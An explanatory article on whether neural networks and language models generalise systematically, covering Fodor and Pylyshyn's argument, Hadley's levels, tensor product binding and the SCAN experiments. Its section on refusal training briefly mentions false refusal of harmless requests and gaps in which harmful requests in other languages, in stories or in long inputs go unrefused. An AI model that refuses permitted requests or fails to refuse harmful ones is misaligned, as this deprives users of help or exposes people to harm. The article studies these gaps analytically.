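# Whether learned behaviours generalise systematically to new combinations and longer inputs

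## What does it mean to generalise systematically?

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new problems by recombining familiar parts. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" without being taught it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have debated since 1988 whether neural networks generalise in the same way. That year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that standard networks could not explain this feature of human thought. The question also matters in practice, because developers use a limited set of examples to teach language models how to behave, and the public then sends those models requests that the examples did not cover.

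### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, compares each output with the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Attention alone carries little information about word order, so most transformers also receive a positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the input.

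A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further, usually on far fewer examples, to give it a particular skill or manner. In refusal training, the fine-tuning examples pair harmful requests with replies that decline them. One side effect is false refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

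Researchers test what a network has learned on inputs they kept out of training. The division into training and test data is called a split. In an in-distribution test, the test inputs come from the same process as the training inputs; in an out-of-distribution test, they come from a different one. The two processes can differ in a single number, such as the maximum number of reasoning steps a problem requires. In one experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), that maximum was four for the training problems. Test problems within the same limit were in distribution, and test sets that ran up to eight or eleven steps were out of distribution, with everything else unchanged. That transformer passed both kinds of test, but many others pass only the in-distribution kind, and their in-distribution scores don't show that they will fail the other.

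### Combination, length and what lies underneath

Compositional generalisation means behaving correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. The smallest parts, such as single words or actions, are called primitives.

Systematicity is a slightly different idea, that the ability to handle one combination brings with it the ability to handle related ones. The computer scientist Hadley (1996) pointed out in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave examples of it but no exact definition. He condensed a later analysis into a formula, in which *a* and *b* stand for things and *R* for a relation such as loving. A thinker is systematic if its makeup causally ensures that it can think or understand *aRb* if and only if it can think or understand *bRa*. Because the makeup must ensure this, two abilities that merely happen to occur together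 do not qualify.

The formula does not take training into account. A network trained on both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" might handle both sentences without having generalised at all. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that judging a system's ability to recombine parts requires knowing which parts it encountered in which contexts. This is mostly impossible to know for large language models, because their training text is too vast to search for everything similar to a test item. Much of the clearest evidence therefore comes from small networks that researchers train from scratch on artificial data.

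Productivity is the ability to handle unboundedly many inputs, including ones longer or more deeply nested than any seen before. It is easily confused with systematicity because both produce a great many sentences. *Learn more by training less* (Frank, 2006) distinguishes them by counting sentences. With *m* nouns and *m* verbs, the pattern noun–verb–noun yields *m*³ sentences. For an adult's vocabulary of several thousand words, that is on the order of ten billion, which is still finite. Only a device such as recursion, which places a sentence inside a sentence, removes the limit. No experiment can cover infinitely many inputs, so researchers instead test length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training.

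A network can fail on new combinations even when they are no longer than its training examples. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained transformers to turn one six-by-six board of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating small blocks. The largest network solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test, but only 55.3% of a set that included combinations of moves whose effects partly cancel. Within that set, it solved 54.3% of the boards with reference solutions of five to eight moves. Length cannot explain those failures, because the training solutions had one to nine moves. Some may have occurred simply because the boards were harder, since moves that cancel leave fewer traces on the board.

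All of this concerns behavioural systematicity, which is about what a system does. Representational systematicity is a property of the internal states that produce the behaviour, and is what Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about. Systematic behaviour is only indirect evidence for it. Vegner and colleagues describe an animal psychology case in which experimenters used a matching task to test whether animals grasp the relations "same" and "different". Some animals solved it by responding to how varied each set of items was, without grasping the relation.

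### Hadley's three levels

In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) ranked new combinations by how far a test sentence departs from the training sentences. He developed the ranking in a better-known 1994 article.

A network shows weak systematicity when it can process new sentences in which each word is in a grammatical position it also occupied in training. In Frank's example, a network trained on "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat" can process "boy chases cat". The combination is new, but "boy" appeared as a subject in training and "cat" as an object.

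Quasi-systematicity also covers sentences inside sentences. A quasi-systematic network can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" if its training included a simple sentence with "Tom" as the object, such as "Jane saw Tom".

Strong systematicity requires the network to process words in grammatical positions they never held in training. "Girl sees boy" tests this if no training sentence had "girl" as its subject or "boy" as its object. Hadley argued that people reach this level early. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard the word as a subject.

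The definition of the top level, strong systematicity, has changed. In 1992 a network could qualify without processing any embedded sentences, but accounts of the 1994 article include them in the requirement. *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning* (Hadley and Hayward, 1995) added that a significant fraction of the vocabulary must be missing from some positions during training. In its experiment, eight of the twelve nouns appeared only as subjects or only as objects. The meaning of a claim of "strong systematicity" therefore depends on which definition its author used.

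The ranking is useful because it can show that a high score reflects only weak systematicity. Hadley examined a network built by Mark St. John and James McClelland, which was trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences in a language and tested on the other 250. It assigned the correct meaning to 97% of the test sentences. Any given noun or verb occurred in any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For a word to be missing from a position in training, all 200 of those sentences would have had to be in the test set, which is extremely unlikely if the test sentences were chosen at random, as they seem to have been. So the 97% almost certainly measured weak systematicity.

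Vegner and colleagues conjecture that the level of systematicity determines productivity, the ability to generalise to longer inputs. Weak systematicity would yield none, because a sentence of unseen length must put at least one word in a new position. Quasi-systematicity would yield some productivity, and strong systematicity would yield full productivity. The conjecture depends on what counts as a position. If the fifth item in a list occupies the same position as the fourth, a longer list contains no new positions, and the conjecture fails for lists.

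### Seven examples and twelve commands

A toy language with four actions (walk, run, jump, look) and three modifiers (once, twice, thrice) illustrates the problem. The actions and modifiers combine into twelve commands, and the correct response to "walk twice" is WALK WALK. The training data contain seven of these commands, with every action and every modifier appearing at least once. Coverage, the share of possible combinations in the training data, is therefore about 58%.

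A learner might take either of two rules from these examples. The full rule repeats the action as many times as the modifier indicates. The capped rule does the same, but only up to the highest number of repetitions of that action in any training example, which is 3 for walk, 2 for run, and 1 for jump and look. For each untrained command, the table gives the full rule's response first and the capped rule's second.

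| | once | twice | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | trained | trained | trained |
| run | trained | trained | RUN RUN RUN / RUN RUN |
| jump | trained | JUMP JUMP / JUMP | JUMP JUMP JUMP / JUMP |
| look | trained | LOOK LOOK / LOOK | LOOK LOOK LOOK / LOOK |

The rules agree on all seven training commands but disagree on the other five. Even if every response must consist of the named action performed one, two or three times, each of those five commands has three possible responses, so 3⁵ = 243 rules, including the full rule, get a perfect training score. The test is only a weak one in Hadley's terms, because every word stays in its usual position.

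Length raises the same problem. Suppose the learner also trains on chains of up to four commands, such as "walk twice and run once and look once", built from the seven trained commands. One possible rule is to carry out every command in the chain, and another is to carry out only the first four. The two rules give the same result on all 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 chains of up to four commands and differ only on longer chains, so even training on all 2,800 would not help the learner distinguish between them.

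### What settles the rule

If the examples fit more than one rule and the network still responds in one particular way, something other than the examples has determined its response. Researchers call this the learner's inductive bias, or its preference, a tendency that comes from the network's design and the training procedure. *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) illustrates it with a quiz question: if *f*(3) is 6, what is *f*(4)? The answer could be 6, 7 or 8, depending on whether *f* is constant, adds three or doubles. Any other number would also fit the example, so the learner's answer shows its bias.

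Their experiments used a task similar to the toy language. Networks learned to map 40 words to 40 symbols, and for 36 of the words they also learned that a preceding "thrice" triples the symbol. The researchers then tested "thrice" with the remaining four words. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. Convolutional networks, which process short windows of neighbouring tokens, tripled the symbol correctly for all four words in 75% of runs. In 82% of runs, the transformers produced the symbol just once, as the capped rule prescribes for "jump thrice". So a network can follow a rule that looks contrived. When the training data included "thrice" examples for only 24 words, the convolutional networks' success fell to 13% of runs.

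Kharitonov and Chaabouni also gave networks a single example, a string of *a*'s paired with an equally long string of *b*'s, and then varied the length of the input by up to ten. Transformers kept producing the original number of *b*'s in more than 97% of runs. LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time, matched the new length in at least 99% of runs when the training string had 40 symbols, and in none when it had 10. These were tiny networks trained on a handful of examples, so their particular preferences are weak evidence about a language model of 2026. The method still applies, though, because a model can be trained on data that fit two rules and then tested on inputs where the rules predict different outputs.

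The design alone does not determine the outcome either. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, or had unequal numbers, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, most of the networks fell into distinct groups, some following the counting rule and others the nesting rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on settings such as weight decay (a pressure during training that keeps weights small) and on the random seed, which fixes the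 starting weights and the order of the examples.

Training data can influence which rule a model learns even when two different rules fit the data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a task in which a shortcut based on position achieves 100% accuracy on the training sequences but fails when the positions change. It proves that a transformer avoids the shortcut if the training data are diverse enough, even though the shortcut fits the diverse data just as well.

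A network can also answer correctly when its training data leave the answer open. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a small transformer that was trained without one entry of a rule and recovered it with up to 100% accuracy on the withheld cases. The researchers found an exact XOR computation in its weights. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so changing either input flips the answer, and a network that copied the most similar example would get it wrong.

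### The same gap in a norm

Suppose a model is trained to follow a norm instead of commands, and the norm is to decline harmful requests. Every refusal example is a short English question, and the other examples show helpful answers to harmless questions of the same kind. The examples all fit the norm its developers intended, but they also fit a narrower one, under which the model declines harmful requests only when they are short English questions and complies with all other requests.

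The examples do not determine what the model should do with many new combinations, such as a harmful request in another language, one phrased as an instruction or as part of a story, or one involving a kind of harm that no example mentions. They also do not determine how it should treat a harmless request that shares vocabulary with harmful ones, which a model following a rule based on alarming words would wrongly refuse. For longer inputs, they do not determine what the model should do when a harmful request appears inside a long document, late in a long conversation, or midway through a task of many steps.

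If requests can involve ten kinds of harm, twenty languages and five forms, there are 1,000 combinations. Examples that are all questions in English can cover at most ten of them, or 1%.

The comparison with the toy language is limited because a learner of the twelve commands has no earlier training, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of French text before anyone fine-tunes it to refuse in English. Its training has therefore covered both parts of a French refusal, at different stages, and the earlier stage shapes its preferences in ways that can't be seen from the refusal examples. The earlier text may even have included French refusals, in which case the combination was not new.

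## Did Fodor and Pylyshyn show that neural networks cannot be systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that a neural network could behave systematically. For example, someone could build one that represents "Mary loves John" whenever it represents "John loves Mary". They objected that nothing in the nature of networks would explain why it had both abilities, whereas people, as far as anyone can tell, always have both. They were arguing against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, and for the Classical view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a digital computer.

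### Two machines and an argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference with two small machines that both infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a physical part, or constituent, and the same rule works however long P and Q are. The connectionist machine has one node that stands for "A and B" and another that stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The first node's label may have parts, but the node itself doesn't, and the machine would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. The same problem can arise if a thousand units replace the first node, because their pattern of activity can stand for "A and B" without any portion of it standing for "A".

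Laid out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. Thinking involves internal states that represent things. Connectionists agreed with this.
2. Mental abilities come in clusters. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, which is systematicity. Nor does anyone infer "John went to the store" from sentences that list two shoppers or four, but not from one that lists three. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this inferential coherence.
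3. People can also, in principle, understand unboundedly many sentences, which is productivity.
4. Symbols with constituents explain all of this. The two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts, so a mind that can form one can form the other, and a single rule handles every list of shoppers.
5. A network of nodes without constituents explains none of it, because any collection of nodes is a possible network. One network might have only the first thought about John and the girl, another only the second.
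6. A network can have constituents, and operations that respond to them, but it then merely implements a Classical system. It describes the machinery that carries out thinking and leaves the Classical account of thinking as it was.
7. So connectionism is either an inadequate theory of the mind or no alternative to the Classical one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn put the least weight on productivity. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had doubted that it is essential to human thought, citing sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost nobody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow other nested sentences, like the nursery rhyme about Jack's house, in which each new clause describes the last animal mentioned. They added that more tape gives a Classical machine more memory without changing its program, while adding units to a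 network changes the network. But they set the dispute aside because they could reach the same conclusion from systematicity, which required a weaker premise.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for systematicity was mostly everyday observation. If people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, someone could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no data on animals, but they doubted that one would often find an animal that could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but couldn't learn the reverse. *Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that some connectionists rejected this starting point and held that the supposed regularities were spurious.

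The argument also depends on words meaning roughly the same thing in every sentence. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same relation in each sentence. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a symbol's meanings in different contexts merely resemble one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had defined a resemblance that would keep such inferences valid. Their reply is relevant to transformers too, because attention changes a word's internal representation depending on its context. A transformer would need part of that representation to stay constant, or some other way of treating the different versions alike.

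The most direct objection challenged the claim that networks lack constituents. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks. Smolensky's attempt became the best known.

### Binding John to a role

Smolensky represented a sentence as a set of roles, such as agent and patient, and the fillers that occupy them. Roles and fillers are both vectors, or lists of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the role by every number in the filler, an operation called the tensor product (⊗). It then adds the bindings together.

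For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1), and let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role be (0.8, −0.6). The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and longer role vectors.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| agent ⊗ John | 0.6, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| patient ⊗ Mary | 2.4, 0.8 | −1.8, −0.6 |
| Sum, "John loves Mary" | 3, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Sum, "Mary loves John" | 2.6, 2.2 | 1.8, −0.4 |

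Adding the two names without their roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences and lose the information about who loves whom. Including the roles makes the two sums different.

To find the agent of "John loves Mary", the network multiplies the first row by the agent role's first number and the second row by its second number, then adds the results. That gives 0.6 × (3, 2) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (1, 2), which is John. The same calculation with the patient role gives 0.8 × (3, 2) − 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (3, 1), which is Mary.

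Unbinding is exact because each role vector has length 1 and the two are at right angles. Multiplying by the agent role therefore returns John's vector unchanged and removes Mary's. If the roles overlapped, with a dot product of 0.5 instead of 0, the same operation would return John plus half of Mary, or (2.5, 2.5), which matches neither vector.

The scheme lets a network represent any name in either role, so "Mary loves John" needs no additional mechanism. It handles productivity less well. If the filler is itself a sentence, binding it to a two-number role doubles its size from four numbers to eight, and the next level of nesting takes sixteen. Without compression, a network of fixed size soon becomes too small to represent deeper nesting.

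### Constituents that are recoverable but not present

Fodor and McLaughlin gave the Classical answer in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). In a Classical machine, whenever the expression "John loves Mary" is on the tape, the word "John" is on the tape too. Smolensky's network contains only the sum. In the example, no row or column of the sum is John's (1, 2) or Mary's (3, 1). Binding (3, 2) to the role (1, 0) and (−1, 1) to the role (0, 1) gives the same four numbers, so nothing in the sum marks John and Mary as its true parts. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that constituents that are not present cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain what the network does.

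In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder called the Classical arrangement concatenative compositionality and contrasted it with functional compositionality. A system has the functional kind if it has general, reliable procedures for building a complex representation from its constituents and for getting them back. Tensor products qualify. But this distinction only labels the disputed property and doesn't settle the causal question of whether a network can use the structure of a sentence while the constituents stay mixed together.

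In 1990, David Chalmers trained one network to compress short sentences into vectors from which it could rebuild them. He trained a second network to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive counterpart, without first rebuilding the sentence. The second network also succeeded on sentences left out of its own training. This was a modest test of generalisation, because Chalmers used only a handful of names and verbs, and training very probably showed each name as both subject and object.

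Tensor products also show, in exact arithmetic, that a network can use structure without having separate constituents. Multiplying the table's sum for "John loves Mary" by the matrix with rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96) gives the table's sum for "Mary loves John". The calculation never produces John's vector or Mary's, and the same matrix swaps agent and patient for any two names. The operation depends on the roles and not on who fills them, just as the Classical machine's rule for "P and Q" does not depend on what P and Q are.

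A defender of the Classical view can reply that such a network merely implements a symbol system, but this conflicts with the complaint about missing constituents. If a Classical system must physically contain its constituents, then the tensor network is not one, and its success counts as a non-Classical explanation. If recoverable constituents are enough, the network may be Classical, but Fodor and McLaughlin lose their grounds for saying that it fails. Fodor and Pylyshyn committed themselves to the stricter reading in 1988, when they wrote that the structure of the symbols must correspond to real physical structure in the brain and must cause the behaviour.

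### Neither design guarantees systematicity

Fodor and McLaughlin raised another objection, which these examples do not answer. A designer can wire a network to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but can just as easily wire one that binds John only to the agent role. They held that systematicity is a law of psychology, so an explanation must show why it has to hold, not just that it holds in some network. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already demanded a mechanism that enforces systematicity in their 1988 paper, and claimed that Classical architecture was the only one known. Hadley observed that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is right, it is doubtful whether any other connectionist system of the time would fare better than Smolensky's. *On being systematically connectionist*, from the mid-1990s, listed several networks that people had put forward as meeting the challenge,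 but reported that no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded in print that any of them did.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that Classical symbols with constituents do not guarantee systematicity either. Two small grammars show why. In the first, a sentence is a name, then "loves", then a name, and each name can be John or Mary. In the second, a sentence is a subject, then "loves", then an object, but the only subject is John and the only object is Mary. Both grammars combine symbols by rules and produce "John loves Mary", but only the first also produces "Mary loves John".

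Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation assumes a grammar of the first kind, in which "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and a noun phrase can fill either position. They criticise a network proposal that used unrelated features for John as agent and John as patient, because it leaves systematicity unexplained. The second grammar has the same flaw, even though it uses symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn also cite evidence that children never distinguish the inner structure of noun phrases by position. This is a reason to think human minds use something like the first grammar, but a symbolic system doesn't have to use one.

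A Classicist might still say that one shared category is the simpler and more natural assumption, and perhaps it is. But then the argument is about which theory needs the less awkward extra assumption, and a network theory can compete there. It can assume a fixed set of roles that every name may fill, or training that rewards shared representations. Neither assumption would guarantee systematicity. Li and colleagues' bracket-judging transformers, described in the previous section, learned different rules from the same kind of data, partly because of their random seeds.

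*Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument fails, but that the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers do not refute the argument's conclusion.

### Why a high score doesn't answer the argument

Many later researchers have treated Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper as a challenge to build a network that scores well on new combinations. Vegner and colleagues object that this confuses behavioural with representational systematicity, because the paper's claims were about internal states.

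A high score is not evidence about a network's representations if a non-systematic method could also have earned it, and Hadley's levels help to detect such cases. If a network passes a test that does require systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would predict that it has systematic representations, so the pass agrees with their theory. The pass would count against their theory only if researchers examined the network and found no such representations, a result Vegner and colleagues say would be a significant theoretical breakthrough.

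Failure is also ambiguous, because a network may lack systematic representations or may have them and not use them. Developmental psychologists face the same difficulty when an infant doesn't search for a hidden toy. The infant may not understand that the toy still exists, or may be distracted or uninterested.

### What researchers find inside language models

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, count an internal state as representing something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses that information.

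Researchers test whether a network's activity contains certain information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, by training a simple classifier called a probe to read it from that activity. To test whether the network uses the information, they change the activity and observe the output. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural impaired a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe would be.

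Some findings suggest that language models have the mechanisms that systematicity needs. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that sufficiently large models use binding vectors to mark which things belong together. The model adds one abstract vector to the representations of an entity and its attribute, and a different one to the next pair. This has a similar purpose to Smolensky's binding, but it works by addition instead of multiplying roles and fillers. However, Vegner and colleagues point out that the experiment never tested the step from *aRb* to *bRa*, because its sentences used relations whose two sides cannot be swapped, such as a person living in a city.

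Function vectors are a second candidate. Researchers extract a vector from a model's activity that corresponds to a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they insert the vector in a different context, the model performs the task there. Because its effect is predictable across contexts, the vector behaves somewhat like a reusable part. However, the researchers insert the vector themselves, so the result does not show that the model combines such parts systematically on its own.

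The clearest mechanisms are in transformers trained on artificial tasks. Millière and Buckner describe one transformer that learned to track variables by using part of its internal space as a memory with addresses. In another, researchers identified which attention heads passed on information about position and which fetched the arguments of a function. These mechanisms are close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lacked, but they come from controlled tasks and may not be typical of language models.

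The first evidence on the other side is a weakness of probes. They can sometimes detect a property that is irrelevant to the task, even one that the researchers distributed in the input as random noise.

In an experiment that Vegner and colleagues describe, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems built from recombinable hidden factors. It solved new problems from the training distribution, and the researchers could decode the factors from its activity, but it failed when the factors came in unfamiliar combinations. The transformer succeeded on such combinations only after the researchers added a second network that took the decoded factors as explicit input. The original transformer therefore encoded the factors but did not use them systematically.

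Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on records of taxi journeys in Manhattan and asked it for turn-by-turn routes. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers forced it off its chosen route, the share of valid routes fell sharply. The transformer could continue ordinary journeys, but it had not learned a consistent map that it could apply to unusual ones.

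The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A model may bind entities reliably in one kind of sentence and rely on a shortcut in another, and finding a mechanism in one task does not show how widely the model uses it. The negative results also come from particular trained networks. They show that a network can predict well without systematic representations, but not whether different training would produce them.

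### The dilemma after language models

Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can acquire systematic computations over vectors with hidden compositional structure. They consider it unsettled whether this amounts to a Classical architecture with a language of thought, meaning an inner system of representations with its own grammar. They also report that critics dispute Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 claim to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge through a special kind of training. That dispute depends partly on whether a model of the mind should match an ideal symbol system, which never has gaps in its competence, or people, who are sometimes unsystematic. A network that makes human-like errors fails by the first standard but may pass by the second.

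Current research also makes the charge of "mere implementation" easier to test. Millière and Buckner set out an account on which a circuit implements an algorithm if its internal states correspond to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the effect that changing the variable would have. In practice the match is usually approximate, and some circuits look more like collections of rules of thumb than one algorithm. Fodor and Pylyshyn's choice between no structure and full implementation leaves little room for such cases. Their argument therefore does not show that networks cannot be systematic, or that a systematic network must be Classical. Its lasting point is that we still have to explain why a systematic network is systematic, which a test score does not do.

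*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) builds tensor products into the attention mechanism used in modern networks. Each object is a sum of bindings, as in the example above, but with roles such as colour and shape. To find the shape of the yellow object, the mechanism scores every stored object by how well its colour matches yellow, then adds the objects together in proportion to their scores. It unbinds the shape role from the result, applies a learned transformation, and binds the outcome to a new role.

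The tests asked a network to copy one feature from one object to another. Given a red circle, a green square and the instruction "shape", the right output is a red square. In one split, the training data included red objects and squares but no red squares. Other splits held out squares, or large objects, in certain positions. On the red squares, one layer of TPR-Attention had a lower average error over five runs than one layer of ordinary attention or a simple residual network, which adds a correction to its input. It also did better when the researchers made features interact, for example by adding a component that mixed shape with colour. Earlier methods had performed poorly under this condition.

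Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz supplied the features directly instead of having the network extract them from images, and they assumed that the role vectors were at right angles. They therefore built in the separate roles that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory to explain. Earlier work has recovered separate features from images, so a network might learn them, but Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz did not test this. They also compared only single layers, and the advantage may not persist when many layers are stacked, as in a language model.

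## Can a network use a newly learned word in new combinations?

Someone who learns the made-up verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks can do the same. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and then dominated machine translation. Their dataset, SCAN, became a standard test of compositional generalisation, and later studies changed the scores and what researchers could infer from them.

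### Thirteen words and 20,910 commands

A network trained on SCAN translates commands into sequences of actions. The commands use 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn", the directions "left" and "right", and "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The six actions are walking, looking, running, jumping, turning left and turning right.

| Command | Actions |
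|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump opposite left after walk twice | WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP |

The grammar has no recursion, so the number of commands is finite. The four ordinary verbs can stand alone, which gives 4 phrases. All five verbs can take a direction, which gives 10 more. Each of those 10 can also include "opposite" or "around", which adds 20 and brings the total to 34. Any of the 34 can occur once, twice or thrice, which makes 102. A full command is either one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

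Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of their networks and trained each one five times. A response counted as correct only if every action in it was right.

### Three ways to divide the commands

Lake and Baroni used a random split, a length split and a split with a new primitive command. They ran the last one twice, once with "turn left" as the new command and once with "jump". Both times, the training set consisted of the new command by itself and all the commands that did not include it.

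| Split | Commands found only in the test set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New primitive, "turn left" | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New primitive, "jump" | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks needed few examples to do well on random splits. One got about 93% right when trained on only 4% of the commands, though its accuracy fell to about 54% when trained on 2% and 5% when trained on 1%. But the random test was easier than the small training sets suggest. Even in the 2% split, every phrase on either side of an "and" or "after" in the test set had already appeared in training, eight times on average, so the network only had to join two familiar halves. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split requires only weak systematicity, the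 lowest of Hadley's levels.

On the length split, the training commands needed at most 22 actions, and the test commands needed more. The best network got only 20.8% of the test commands right, partly because it stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to continue until its output had the right length, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, but it still did worse on longer sequences, falling from about 96% on commands with 24 actions to 23% on those with 48. Another network succeeded only on test commands of eight or nine words. In training, every sequence of 20 or more actions had come from a command of that length, but the test set also included shorter commands such as "jump around left thrice", which has four words and needs 24 actions.

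### Why "jump" is harder than "turn left"

"Jump" and "turn left" appear equally often in training, because Lake and Baroni repeated the new command until it made up about 10% of all training presentations. But in the "turn left" version, the network also learns to produce the action LTURN in many longer outputs, even though "turn left" never appears inside a longer command. For example, "walk left and jump left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. In the "jump" version, the action JUMP appears in only one training example, as the whole answer to "jump".

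A later experiment in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation. It changed the meaning of "jump" so that the word produced WALK. In the training data, "jump" still appeared only by itself, but the action it produced now appeared in many combinations. A transformer trained on this version scored almost perfectly.

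Lake and Baroni also compared the internal states that commands produced, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. Nothing in its training led the network to group "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes this kind of generalisation as fuzzy and based on similarity.

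Although the network scored well on "turn left", it made 45 errors in a typical run, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the first command would be very unlikely to get wrong.

### How many examples does a network need?

Lake and Baroni next added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining longer "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. People presumably don't need any of these added examples, though Lake and Baroni did not test human participants.

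These numbers depend heavily on how the network trains. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) set aside some training examples and used them to decide when to stop training. Their best network scored 12.5% on "jump" with no added commands, 58.2% with one and 99.6% with 32. They also repeated a small translation experiment in which a network learned "I am daxy" and its French equivalent, then had to translate eight new sentences containing "daxy". Lake and Baroni's network had translated one of the eight correctly, and the new one averaged 70.8%.

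The "jump" split might measure how quickly a network learns a new word rather than how well it combines words. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) therefore tested new combinations of words that were each common in training. It used the recurrent network that had done best overall in the original study.

| Combination missing from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.4% |
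| Any verb followed directly by "right", such as "run right" | 23.5% |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | 47.6% |
| Any verb with "around right" | 2.5% |

The network easily extended "around right" to "jump" after seeing it with the other three verbs. It could not infer "around right" from "around left" and "right", although the training commands showed in many ways that left and right mirror each other. The network also did badly on "run right", which is shorter than the "run opposite right" it had trained on, so length wasn't the only obstacle.

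Loula and colleagues tested how much exposure would fix the problem with "around right". After training on the phrase with one other verb, in about 1,100 different commands, the network was almost perfectly accurate on "jump around right". With 64 such commands it reached about 70%, and its accuracy peaked at 512. They interpreted the slow rise as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence about particular cases instead of finding the rule. That's plausible, but the accuracies are averages over five runs, and an average can rise gradually even if each run improves suddenly.

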